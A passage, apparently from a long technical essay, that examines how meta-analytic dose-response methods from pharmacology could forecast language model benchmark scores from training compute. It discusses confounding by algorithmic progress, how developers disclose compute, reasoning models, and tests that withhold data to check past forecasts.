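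*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) found a similar pattern when it used pooled results to predict new studies. Adding studies hardly improved central forecasts from models without covariates, but did improve those from meta-regressions. With few studies, a bias-corrected meta-regression gave wide, conservative intervals.

The analyst also rarely knows the right covariates in advance. Testing ten irrelevant, independent covariates at the usual 5% level gives a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. Choosing one or two covariates before looking at the results is safer.

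Another check is to leave out one family at a time. Willis and Riley fit the meta-regression to the remaining studies, predict the omitted one and combine the errors into a single test. A covariate that only fits noise shouldn't improve these predictions. But every omitted family lies within the existing range of compute, so the test can't show whether the covariate's effect continues beyond that range.

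### What the ceiling hides

Percentages can make a distant forecast look better than a nearby one. The table repeats the worked example, with 40 families and no results from the new family, at different levels of compute.

| Compute (FLOP) | Central forecast | 95% interval | Width in points | Half-width in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 50% | 25% to 75% | 50 | 1.10 |
| 10^24 | 71% | 43% to 89% | 46 | 1.18 |
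| 10^25 | 86% | 61% to 96% | 35 | 1.37 |
| 10^26 | 94% | 74% to 99% | 25 | 1.65 |
| 10^27 | 97% | 84% to 99.6% | 16 | 1.98 |

Because the S-shaped curve flattens near 100%, the interval shrinks from 50 percentage points to 16 even though the uncertainty about the model's ability nearly doubles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model's score on a multiple-choice benchmark can stop improving while its loss continues to fall.

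At 10^26 FLOP, a model at the bottom of the interval would make about 20 times as many mistakes as one at the top. If a job required 20 correct answers in a row, each as difficult as a test question and independent of the others, the model at the bottom would finish it 0.2% of the time and the model at the top 77% of the time. A model at the central forecast of 94% accuracy would finish it 27% of the time.

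Expressing the interval in compute avoids the ceiling on scores. At the average slope, 1.65 logits corresponds to a factor of about 70 in compute, so the new model could perform like an average-family model trained with 70 times more compute, or 70 times less. A harder benchmark would also show the difference in scores, but the forecaster would have to estimate that benchmark's curve from weaker models, many of which may score close to zero.

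## Is training compute comparable enough across models to serve as a dose?

Training compute is a less consistent measure of dose than milligrams of a drug. Ten milligrams of tirzepatide is the same dose in 2026 as it was in 2022, but laboratories keep finding ways to get better models from the same compute, and they have started to spend compute in new ways. Many of them also don't say how much they use. The worked forecast nevertheless treated 10^26 FLOP as the same dose for every model.

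### Newer models have more of everything

Nobody assigns compute to laboratories at random, so a model trained with more compute is usually also newer, with better training text and methods. The invented example below has three model families, each with a smaller and a larger model, scored in points on a scale with no upper limit.

| Family | Year | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain per tenfold compute |
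|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 20 points at 10^22 FLOP | 24 points at 10^23 | 4 |
| B | 2024 | 32 points at 10^23 FLOP | 37 points at 10^24 | 5 |
| C | 2026 | 44 points at 10^24 FLOP | 50 points at 10^25 | 6 |

The best-fitting straight line through all six models rises by 10.5 points for every tenfold increase in compute, but the gain within each family is at most 6 points. The line is steeper because it includes gains from better methods as well as from compute. At 10^23 FLOP, for instance, family B scores 8 points more than family A. This is ecological bias, which also affects comparisons between drug trials.

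Suppose the developer of family C trains a model with 10^27 FLOP now, using its current methods. The pooled line through all the models predicts a score of 71 points, while family C's own slope predicts 62. If the developer instead waits until 2030, and the largest models keep gaining 13 points every two years, the model will score 76, which is closer to the pooled line's prediction. A slope across families is therefore a usable shortcut only while compute and methods improve together at the same relative pace as before.

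Adding the release year to the regression solves the problem in this example. The slope falls to 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, which matches the average slope within families, and the estimated gain from better methods is another 7.5 points every two years. But this works only because the families overlap in compute. If each new family had started far above the largest model of the one before, the estimate would depend almost entirely on comparisons among the few models within each family.

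### A regression with the year in it

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest thing to a meta-regression of published results. It collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and from the team's own tests of 25 models. About 231 had enough information to use. These date from 2012 to 2023 and span more than eight orders of magnitude in compute. The response variable is the loss on one of three standard test texts.

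The regression is the Chinchilla formula with the release year Y added:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b set how fast each penalty shrinks per year when parameters and tokens are held fixed. A and B differ between test texts, but all models share the exponents and the yearly rates, so this is level 2 sharing with the year as a covariate. The formula omits irreducible loss because it could not be estimated from the data.

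One year of progress reduces the data penalty as much as multiplying the training data by e^(b/β) would, so the data needed for a given loss halves every (β/b) × ln 2 years. A similar expression gives the halving time for parameters. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two combine into a halving time for compute, estimated at 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

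Ho and colleagues chose this formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The table gives the average squared error for some of the candidate formulas, each at its best setting.

| Candidate | Error |
|---|---|
| Chosen formula | 0.0486 |
| Exponents also change over time | 0.0486 |
| Progress only in the use of data | 0.0487 |
| Progress only in the use of parameters | 0.0493 |
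| Separate exponents for transformers | 0.0501 |
| No progress over time | 0.0631 |
| Compute in place of parameters and tokens | 0.7205 |

The data show clearly that methods improved, but not how. Formulas in which laboratories only got better at using data and formulas in which they only got better at using parameters predict almost equally well. Ho and colleagues explain that new methods and larger models arrived together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. When they tried to estimate progress without transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, the interval for the halving time ran from −31 to 35 months.

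The poor fit of the compute-only formula in the last row suggests a problem with the fitting as well as with compute as a dose. A formula with compute alone should do worse than the chosen formula here, because the ratio of parameters to tokens varied by more than five orders of magnitude in these models. But the chosen formula explains about 91% of the variation, which implies a total variance of about 0.54. If both figures use the same scale, the compute-only formula did worse than predicting the average loss for every model.

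### Laboratories choose their own dose

Year can't account for differences between laboratories in the same year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the 2024 regression treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given time. But some laboratories have better methods than others, and laboratories probably decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

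In a simplified version where only the amount of data matters, Whitfill's analysis gives

estimated β = true β × (1 + c/v)

where c is the covariance between the hidden quality of a laboratory's methods and the logarithm of its dataset size, and v is the variance of the logarithm of dataset size after removing its trend over time. If the best laboratories also use the most data, c is positive, and the estimated effect of data is too large. But a laboratory with excellent methods might not need much data to beat its rivals, which would make c negative. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and as 93% when it was −0.5.

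Controlled experiments can't have this bias because they hold methods fixed. They give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 regression gave about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill calculates that the regression overstates the rate of progress about ninefold, but warns that the two figures could differ for many other reasons.

One such reason is the omission of the irreducible loss, which makes the fitted exponent smaller, as it did in Kaplan and colleagues' study. The omission also reduces the yearly rate b in roughly the same proportion, so the halving time barely changes, because it depends only on the ratio of b and the exponent. The ninefold figure is therefore probably too high, but the objection still stands and applies to any regression across laboratories.

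### Methods that work better at scale

So far, better methods have raised a family's intercept. If a new method makes training twice as efficient at every level of compute, it moves the whole curve and leaves the slope alone. The slope changes if the benefit depends on compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C by the new method matches an old-method model with m × C. On a scale where scores rise in a straight line with log C, the new method gives

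score = a + b log(m × C)

If m is constant, the old line moves up by b log m. If m grows as C^s, the slope becomes b × (1 + s).

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard networks before transformers, on the same web text. Their models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. Loss above an irreducible 1.9 fell with training compute C as 86.2/C^0.093 for transformers and 39.7/C^0.067 for LSTMs.

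These formulas imply that a transformer needs about 7 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP, 26 times less at 10^18 and 340 times less at 10^22. The transformer's slope is 39% steeper on a logarithmic scale, so a meta-analyst who gave both architectures a common slope would get both slopes wrong.

Most other changes hardly affected the slope. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer without four improvements made since the original design, and its exponent was 0.089. The difference of about 4% is much smaller than the spread between the LLaMA families' benchmark slopes. This is encouraging for pooling recent models, though the experiment didn't vary the training text or anything after the main training run.

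Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from just two changes, the move to transformers and Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between parameters and data. The benefit of both changes depends on the amount of compute, and at 10^16 FLOP the total gain might be only 20-fold.

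The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but the size of the large-scale gain is very uncertain. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain between 485 and 35,860 times. A conference abstract for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930 times, about double the current figure.

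The 2024 regression found no need for separate transformer exponents, but the term for the year may have absorbed transformers' steeper slope, since transformers are both newer and larger than earlier models. The test of whether exponents changed over time was also weak. It made them depend on the logarithm of the year, and if that is the calendar year, the logarithm rises by less than 0.1% between 2012 and 2023. Only a very large coefficient could have produced a visible change, and the fitting method penalized large coefficients.

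*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) had already found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.7 months, so a single yearly rate can't describe both.

### The 2026 debate

For forecasting, knowing which current methods depend on scale matters more than knowing what happened to LSTMs. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, argues that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, probably depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from this design, but Forethought cites one study that estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimated a twentyfold gain at 10^20. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both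 found that it grows with compute.

Some training methods may become less useful at scale. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering out low-quality text helps small training runs but eventually hurts large ones. A model family that filters heavily would then perform better at low compute but improve more slowly as compute increases.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a formula to show how the usual way of measuring progress can fail. Analysts usually assume that capability equals A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods, and calculate A by dividing capability by compute. The paper's extreme alternative is min(A, T) × T. Under this formula, better methods help only while there is enough compute to use them. If compute stops growing, capability levels off at T², however good the methods become.

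Davidson (2026) replies in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the error may be small if a company compares each generation with the one just before it. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. Compared at the 2025 level of compute, they look 2.5 times as efficient. This error is far smaller than when an analyst compares today's models with LSTMs.

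That is also reasonable advice for forecasters, because it limits how far the comparison has to extend and because the choice of baseline can determine the result. Gundlach and colleagues show that the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year when they measure it against LSTMs, but not at all when they measure it against ordinary transformers, if the gain over ordinary transformers is a constant factor of two.

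A meta-regression can include an interaction term, which lets the effect of compute change with the year or the method. Estimating this term requires model families from different years that each cover a wide range of compute. In their 2025 benchmark study, Ho and colleagues had too few such models to test whether progress depends on scale.

### A second and a third dose

Until about 2024, training a language model mostly meant pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The resulting "reasoning models" write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they also use more compute per question.

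Models with the same pre-training compute can differ in capability. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scores 140.4 on the Epoch AI capabilities index, while Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model built from it, scores 145.1. Epoch assumes that the extra training added between 1% and 100% to the original compute. At the recent rate of progress, the best models took nearly four months to gain 4.7 points.

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger. If performance rose with compute as steeply as it does in the LLaMA families, compute alone would have had to rise at least 190-fold to explain the step. Epoch's estimates of the two models' training compute differ by a factor of about three, and even the most extreme values in its ranges differ by a factor of only 24.

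Anyone who tests a reasoning model also has to decide how much compute it may use. Epoch's index therefore lists scores for models at particular settings, such as "GPT-5 (high)" and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking. A benchmark score is a response to at least three doses: pre-training, reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use.

Test-time compute has become harder to interpret. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two outcomes when a model gets more compute for a task than it ever used on one in training. In the first, the extra compute doesn't help, so a model that learned with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning gains nothing from a million. In the second, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, performance keeps rising. Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were of the first kind, and that laboratories began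 to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

Tillman proposes measuring compute extrapolation by comparing a model's gains above the training limit with the gains its earlier curve would have predicted. Suppose a model gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute per task, up to the limit. Raising compute to a hundred times the limit would add nothing if the model showed no compute extrapolation, and 10 points if it kept half its earlier slope.

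A pooled curve from models of the first kind would miss those 10 points. Outsiders can't easily correct for this because they don't know how much compute a model used per task in training. A tester could run the model at several budgets and report the whole curve, which would at least show whether scores are still rising at the largest budget.

### The acceleration of 2024

If a new dose came into use, the rate of progress should have changed. Epoch AI analysed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and fitted trends to the 17 that set a new record on its index. Two straight lines joined in April 2024 fitted better than one. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards.

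The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the speed-up is March 2023 to August 2024. The speed-up is therefore fairly well supported, but its size and timing are uncertain. Extending the earlier trend from April 2024 would have given a forecast for the end of 2025 that was about 12 points too low, roughly half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

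Epoch found a similar change in results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete in half of attempts, measured by how long they take a human. Growth in this measure sped up by 40% around October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) repeated the test with eight kinds of curve, scoring each by how well it predicted the six months after the data it was fitted to. Three of four measures showed an acceleration: the index, METR's task lengths and a combination of mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

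The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, unlike in the settings that recent reinforcement learning has focused on. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration. Epoch warns that the other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

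A meta-regression could handle this by giving reasoning models their own intercept and slope, much as a drug analyst would treat a new class of drug separately. But the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that happened within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more compute at the time of use. The regression can estimate their combined effect, but not what would happen if a laboratory increased only one of them.

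These are also trends over time, and on their own they don't show that the effect of compute changed, because faster growth in compute would produce the same pattern. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observes that capabilities kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which suggests that other causes mattered.

### Who discloses the dose?

Epoch AI has published a table of 33 models, released between 2019 and November 2025, that METR tested. The table gives a training compute figure for only 15 of them, and for eight it has neither a figure nor a note about compute. The figures come from very different kinds of evidence.

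| Model | Estimated FLOP | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Published parameters, tokens and chip hours |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | Published chip hours, with assumed efficiency and extra training |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 × 10^25 | Chief executive's remark about the cost, with assumed chip prices |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 (0.8 to 4.4) | Scattered public information |
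| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 (2 to 20) | Reconstruction from outside |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Estimate for Grok 3, plus a guess based on a slide |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No figure | "Very likely" above 10^25 |

Developers that release their models for download tend to disclose the most about training compute. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave parameter and token counts. OpenAI gave the chip hours for its downloadable gpt-oss-120b, but outsiders had to estimate GPT-5's compute. Epoch has only a probable lower limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and no note for o3. There seems to be no comparable public list for models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether any leading closed developer now discloses more.

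For five of the models without a figure, Epoch's notes mention an estimate based on benchmark scores. Such an estimate helps in judging roughly how large a model is, but it would be useless in a dose-response curve because the analyst would be predicting the response from a dose that was itself estimated from the response. The model would lie close to the curve whatever its real compute was.

Reinforcement learning makes the totals even less certain. For Grok 4, Epoch assumed reinforcement learning added between 10% and 100% to pre-training compute, and used a middle value.

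### How errors in the dose change the slope

Random errors in the dose usually make a curve too flat. If V is the variance of the true logarithm of compute across models, and U is the variance of the errors in it, then

estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + U)

Epoch's range for GPT-5's training compute covers a factor of ten. If that is a 90% interval, the error has a standard deviation of about 0.3 in log10 units. In a dataset of small to very large models, where log10 compute has a standard deviation of 1, errors of this size would flatten the estimated slope by only 8%. Among frontier models alone, the true standard deviation might be no more than 0.3, and the estimated slope would then be at most half the true one.

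The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true compute. If an analyst's figures are instead good estimates that already account for the uncertainty, the errors may distort the slope only a little. An error that affects a whole family equally, such as a wrong token count, changes the family's intercept but not its slope.

Other errors make the curve too steep. If analysts count only pre-training, they understate the dose most for the newest models, which also have the highest scores. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a larger one, has a similar effect, because analysts usually leave out the larger model's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the larger BERT model with about 3% of its training compute. If such models were common among the high scorers in a dataset, the dose would seem far more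 powerful than it is.

Missing models are another problem. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. The 2024 study, which covered earlier years and only pre-training, estimated a factor of about 3 a year. In the online discussion of the 2025 estimate, a defender acknowledged that it leaves out closed models whose compute is poorly known, and expected this to make the figure too low.

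Random error flattens the curve, but undercounting and better methods steepen it, so the biases may partly cancel. Nobody can tell from the published data by how much.

### Does effective compute solve the problem?

One reply is that the dose should be effective compute, which researchers often use instead of raw compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. If this year's methods are ten times as efficient as last year's, a run of 10^25 FLOP this year counts as 10^26 FLOP with last year's methods.

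Converting better methods into extra compute seems to work well in the invented example at the start. Two years of better methods add 7.5 points, as much as a 32-fold increase in compute at the within-family slope of 5 points per tenfold increase. If compute in each new family counts for 32 times as much as in the family before, a single line passes within half a point of all six models.

But the line contains no new information. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, then after t years

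score = a + b log(C × g^t) = a + b log C + (b log g) × t

This is equivalent to the regression that includes release year. The families fall on one line because the analyst chose g so that they would. To place a future model on that line, a forecaster has to know its efficiency, but the analyst inferred efficiency from the scores of past models.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess for g is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Over two years, that interval compounds to between 4 and 2,500. At the worked forecast's slope of 0.9 logits per tenfold increase, a laboratory whose model now scores 50% could expect a score between 63% and 96% in two years with the same compute.

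A forecaster could instead predict the rise in scores directly. An analyst divides the yearly gain in scores by the slope to get effective compute, then multiplies by the same slope to forecast scores, so the conversion adds a step without making the forecast more accurate. But the yearly gain is itself uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated it directly from individual models in their 2025 benchmark study, and the gain at a given level of compute ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 capability units a year.

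Effective compute does help if someone can measure the efficiency without using the scores of the model they want to predict. A laboratory can do this by training small models with its old and new methods and comparing them. It has to compare them at several sizes, because a single comparison at 10^16 FLOP would have put the transformer's advantage at a factor of 7, while the extrapolated advantage at 10^22 FLOP is about 340. These runs also provide the small models from the new family that narrowed the interval most in the worked forecast, but outsiders rarely see them.

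In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) argues that the definition of compute should exclude efficiency. Lu defines "logical compute" as the work that a standard, dense version of the model would require, and puts efficiency gains from better hardware, software and design into a separate term. If the dose included these gains, its meaning would change with every improvement, and the scaling law would lose its stable baseline. Keeping them separate is good practice for a meta-analysis because the dose has to mean the same thing in every study.

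Total compute, the sum of pre-training and reinforcement learning compute, is a better candidate because it is a physical quantity, and it would correct the undercounting in recent models. However, adding the two assumes that an operation has the same effect in both kinds of training, and Kimi K2 Thinking is a reason to doubt that. Inference compute fits even less well into the sum because every new task uses more of it.

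It would be safer to treat the three as separate doses, as drug researchers do when patients take several medicines together. A developer knows all three for its own models and could fit a dose-response curve with them now. An outsider has to guess at least two for most closed models, and any forecast interval has to include the uncertainty in those guesses.

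## How accurate have forecasts from pooled curves been?

No pooling of scaling curves that fully follows the pharmacological method is available to test, but researchers have tested several closely related methods by withholding some results and predicting them from the rest. The strength of this evidence depends on which results they withheld.

A fair test of a pooled curve fits it to earlier or smaller models, predicts later or larger ones, and hides whole families or developers at a time. Hiding one model at random is an easier test. If an analyst hides one of 100 models from 20 developers, the other 99 will usually include models with the same architecture and training text, whereas a frontier forecaster has to predict a larger model, often from a new family. A fair test also needs a baseline, because an average error of 5 points is only slightly better than assuming no change if that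 gives an error of 6.

### Leaving out whole studies

The leave-one-study-out test by Willis and Riley combines the prediction errors into a single number:

Vn = Σ (yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ)² / (var(yᵢ) + var(ŷ₋ᵢ))

Here yᵢ is the result of study i, ŷ₋ᵢ is the prediction from all the other studies, and the two variances are their squared standard errors. If the predictions are right apart from sampling error, each study adds 1 to the total on average. A total much larger than the number of studies means the pooled result doesn't apply to new settings. The terms are correlated because each study also helps predict the others, so Willis and Riley compare the total with a weighted sum of chi-squared distributions instead of a single one.

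The usual test for heterogeneity, Cochran's Q, measures how far each study lies from an average that includes it. In simulations, Q and Vn performed similarly with 50 studies. With fewer studies, Vn detected more real failures but also produced more false positives. This tradeoff matters for scaling research because few datasets contain 50 independent families.

Vn is a strict test. Without covariates, a meta-analysis satisfies its null hypothesis only if every study has the same true effect, and Willis and Riley expect most meta-analyses to fail. If covariates are included, they have to explain all the real differences between studies. Suppose the other families predict that a new family will gain 0.9 logits per tenfold increase in compute, but it gains 0.6, and both figures have a standard error of 0.1. This family adds 0.09 / 0.02 = 4.5 to Vn, which looks like a failed forecast. But if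 slopes vary between families with a τ of 0.2, a forecaster should add τ² to the denominator, and the contribution falls to 0.09 / 0.06 = 1.5. The observed gain is then consistent with the prediction interval, even though the central forecast was too high.

### Averages and single tasks

In an early test of pooled benchmark forecasts, David Owen (2024) related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, to training compute. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen found that compute could predict the aggregate score but not the scores on individual tasks.

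Averaging explains much of why forecasts are more accurate for the average across tasks than for single tasks. If the forecasts for 25 tasks each have an independent error of 15 points, the forecast for their average has an error of only 3. Errors that all the tasks share don't cancel, however, so a general speed-up in progress would affect the average as much as it affects a single task.

### New models at familiar levels of compute

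The easiest of the later tests involves new models but no new doses. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and tested another 2,400 models themselves. Most of the models are fine-tuned versions of well-known base models. The dose is the base model's pre-training compute, so all versions of Llama 3 8B have the same dose, regardless of later training.

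Zhang and colleagues don't estimate the average score at each level of compute. They estimate a capability boundary, a score that 98% of models at that level should not exceed:

boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + b log C)

Here y₀ is the floor and L is the height of the rise. The fitting method penalizes each model in proportion to its distance from the boundary, multiplying that distance by 0.98 for models above and 0.02 for models below. The penalty per unit of distance is therefore 49 times as large for models above, so the best-fitting boundary has about 2% of models above it.

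The study divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. It fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and checked that boundary against the next period, using only levels of compute that both periods covered. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

| Boundary | Coverage error in the next period (points) | Average penalty in the next period (× 1,000) |
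|---|---|---|
| One score for all levels of compute | 3.60 | 6.23 |
| One score for each range of compute | 2.81 | 5.00 |
| Flexible rising curve | 2.41 | 4.92 |
| S-curve | 2.21 | 4.93 |

Coverage error is the gap between 98% and the share of models that actually fell below the boundary. The S-curve's error of 2.2 points is therefore a difference in the share of models, not in benchmark scores. A boundary fixed at a score of 100% would be useless, yet its coverage error would be exactly 2 points, slightly better than the S-curve's. The average penalty grows with the distance between the boundary and the models below it, so it can identify such a boundary as a bad one. By that measure, using compute reduced the error by 21%, and the S-curve did as well as the flexible curve.

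On four benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), coverage stayed within 2 points of 98% from one period to the next. More new models than expected exceeded the boundary on the mathematics benchmark MATH and, to a lesser extent, on the instruction-following test IFEval, mainly in the earliest comparison.

This stability is weaker evidence than it looks because the same base models recur in every period. Llama 3 8B alone was the base for 167, 113, 156 and 197 models in the four periods. The test therefore mostly shows that people who fine-tuned the same base models seldom got much better results a few months later. It is less useful for forecasting how the next base model will perform.

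The 2,400 additional models are a harder test because they include new base models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with releases up to March 2026. The old boundary generally stayed above their best scores, except in mathematics. There the boundary rose mainly at high compute and hardly at all at low compute, so the curve became steeper. This steepening would be expected if the newer training methods work better on larger models, and a statistical model with a constant yearly shift would not capture this change.

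Zhang and colleagues also fitted a boundary to parameter counts and release dates. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attainable MATH score rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. The MMLU-Pro score rose from 15% to 52%, although it had looked stable from quarter to quarter, so a curve that holds for three months may not hold for three years. Part of the increase probably reflects extra compute, since developers now train models of a given size on more text.

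### Attainable scores and average scores

An average curve predicts what a typical developer will get from a given amount of compute, while a boundary predicts what a very good one will get. In the earlier worked forecast, the average family scored 71%, or 0.9 logits, at 10^24 FLOP. Individual models varied around that with a standard deviation of 0.57 logits, so the 98th percentile is 0.9 + 2.05 × 0.57 = 2.07 logits, or 89%. An average family would need about 20 times the compute to reach 89%.

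Frontier models are usually closer to the boundary than to the average, because their developers are among the best and people call a model "frontier" partly for its high scores. A forecaster who uses an average curve for them will tend to underestimate their scores.

The boundary also differs from the best score, which rises as more people train models, even if training hasn't improved. In the example distribution, the best of 50 models will typically score about 90%, and the best of 500 about 93%. The best score is also sensitive to outliers. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH, while the next best version of the same model scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues don't try to establish why, but they mention leaked test questions as a possible cause of such results. A single case like this has little effect on a 98% boundary.

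A random-effects model can provide both targets, since an analyst can read any percentile from the estimated distribution of families. But that requires assuming the right shape for the distribution's tail, which a few dozen families can't confirm. Fitting the boundary directly avoids assuming a normal distribution, but it needs many models at each level of compute. There are thousands of fine-tuned open models but only a handful of frontier ones.

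Boundaries describe fine-tuned models better than base models. Zhang and colleagues found that a base model trained with more compute often scored lower than one trained with less, whereas the best fine-tuned scores rose much more consistently with compute. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on MATH and IFEval, so forecasts for those two tests depend heavily on post-training.

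### A developer that the curve has never seen

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, hid whole developers. The data are 34 frontier models from ten developers, released between June 2024 and March 2026. The dose is not compute, which most of these developers don't disclose. Amin instead predicts a model's score on the science test GPQA Diamond from its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. For all 34 models, the fitted line is

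GPQA = 46.4 + 0.513 × SWE-bench

Amin then fitted the line without one developer's models and used it to predict them.

| Hidden developer | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.5 |
| Google | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek | 10.6 |
| Anthropic | 12.4 |
| Average | 9.2 |

For comparison, the full line has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 8.2 points on the models used to fit it, or an average error of about 6.5 points if the errors are roughly normal. Hiding the developer thus seems to increase the error by about 40%. The reported correlation of 0.72 implies that GPQA scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so even on the models in the fit, knowing the SWE-bench score reduces the typical error by only about 30%.

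Developers differ in slope as well as level. Each extra point on SWE-bench was associated with 1.15 more points on GPQA for Google's models and 0.23 for DeepSeek's. Each slope comes from only four to ten releases, so some of the fivefold difference must be noise. The compute used to run a model also affects where it falls relative to the line. GPT-5.4 moved 7.8 points when it ran at a higher compute setting.

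Five models released after Amin had fixed the line all fell within its 95% prediction interval of ±16.2 points. This is a real forecast, but a very weak test. If the interval's true coverage were only 55%, all five models would still fall inside it 5% of the time. And for a model that scores 81% on SWE-bench, the interval runs from 72% to 104%, so only a result below 72% could fall outside it.

### Larger models from the same family

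Extrapolating within a model family avoids differences between developers but requires predicting at doses outside the data. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, the best methods were off by 5 to 7 points when predicting models that were often four to ten times larger than the other models from the same family in the data. Forecasts of loss that used borrowed parameters were off by less than 1% to 37%.

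It is hard to forecast performance on difficult tests from small models, because they all score close to zero. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) instead show a model an expert's solution and record how well it would have predicted each token, since a model that can't solve a problem may still predict many of the steps. One such measure is how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely ones, with extra weight on rare tokens.

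These measures follow smooth power laws during training. When Patel and colleagues extrapolated from early checkpoints to 18 times the compute, their forecasts of benchmark scores had roughly half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute.

They also ranked 18 models from six families on held-out tests. The correlation between predicted and actual ranks was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. This is mainly evidence about new tests rather than new models, because the measures were chosen using a random 60% of the same 18 models. A ranking also doesn't give a score, so it can't replace a dose-response forecast. But a pooled analysis could use the measures as its response variable, and small models would then no longer score at the floor.

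van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, keep the benchmark but make it easier. A hint can be part of a correct solution in the prompt, or the influence of a stronger model on the choice of each token. They fit a single curve to all hint levels at once:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the hint level, F is a floor, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast score on the original benchmark. The method is a form of pooling in which each hint level is like a separate test with its own intercept, but all levels share the slope β₁, so scores from the easier versions can determine the slope for the hard one.

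The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The largest model scored 25.9% on the school mathematics test GSM8K.

| Method | Largest compute in the fit (FLOP) | Distance to the forecast | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted curve | 10^20 | 1,000-fold | less than 3 |
| Standard curve | 10^20 | 1,000-fold | 13 too low |
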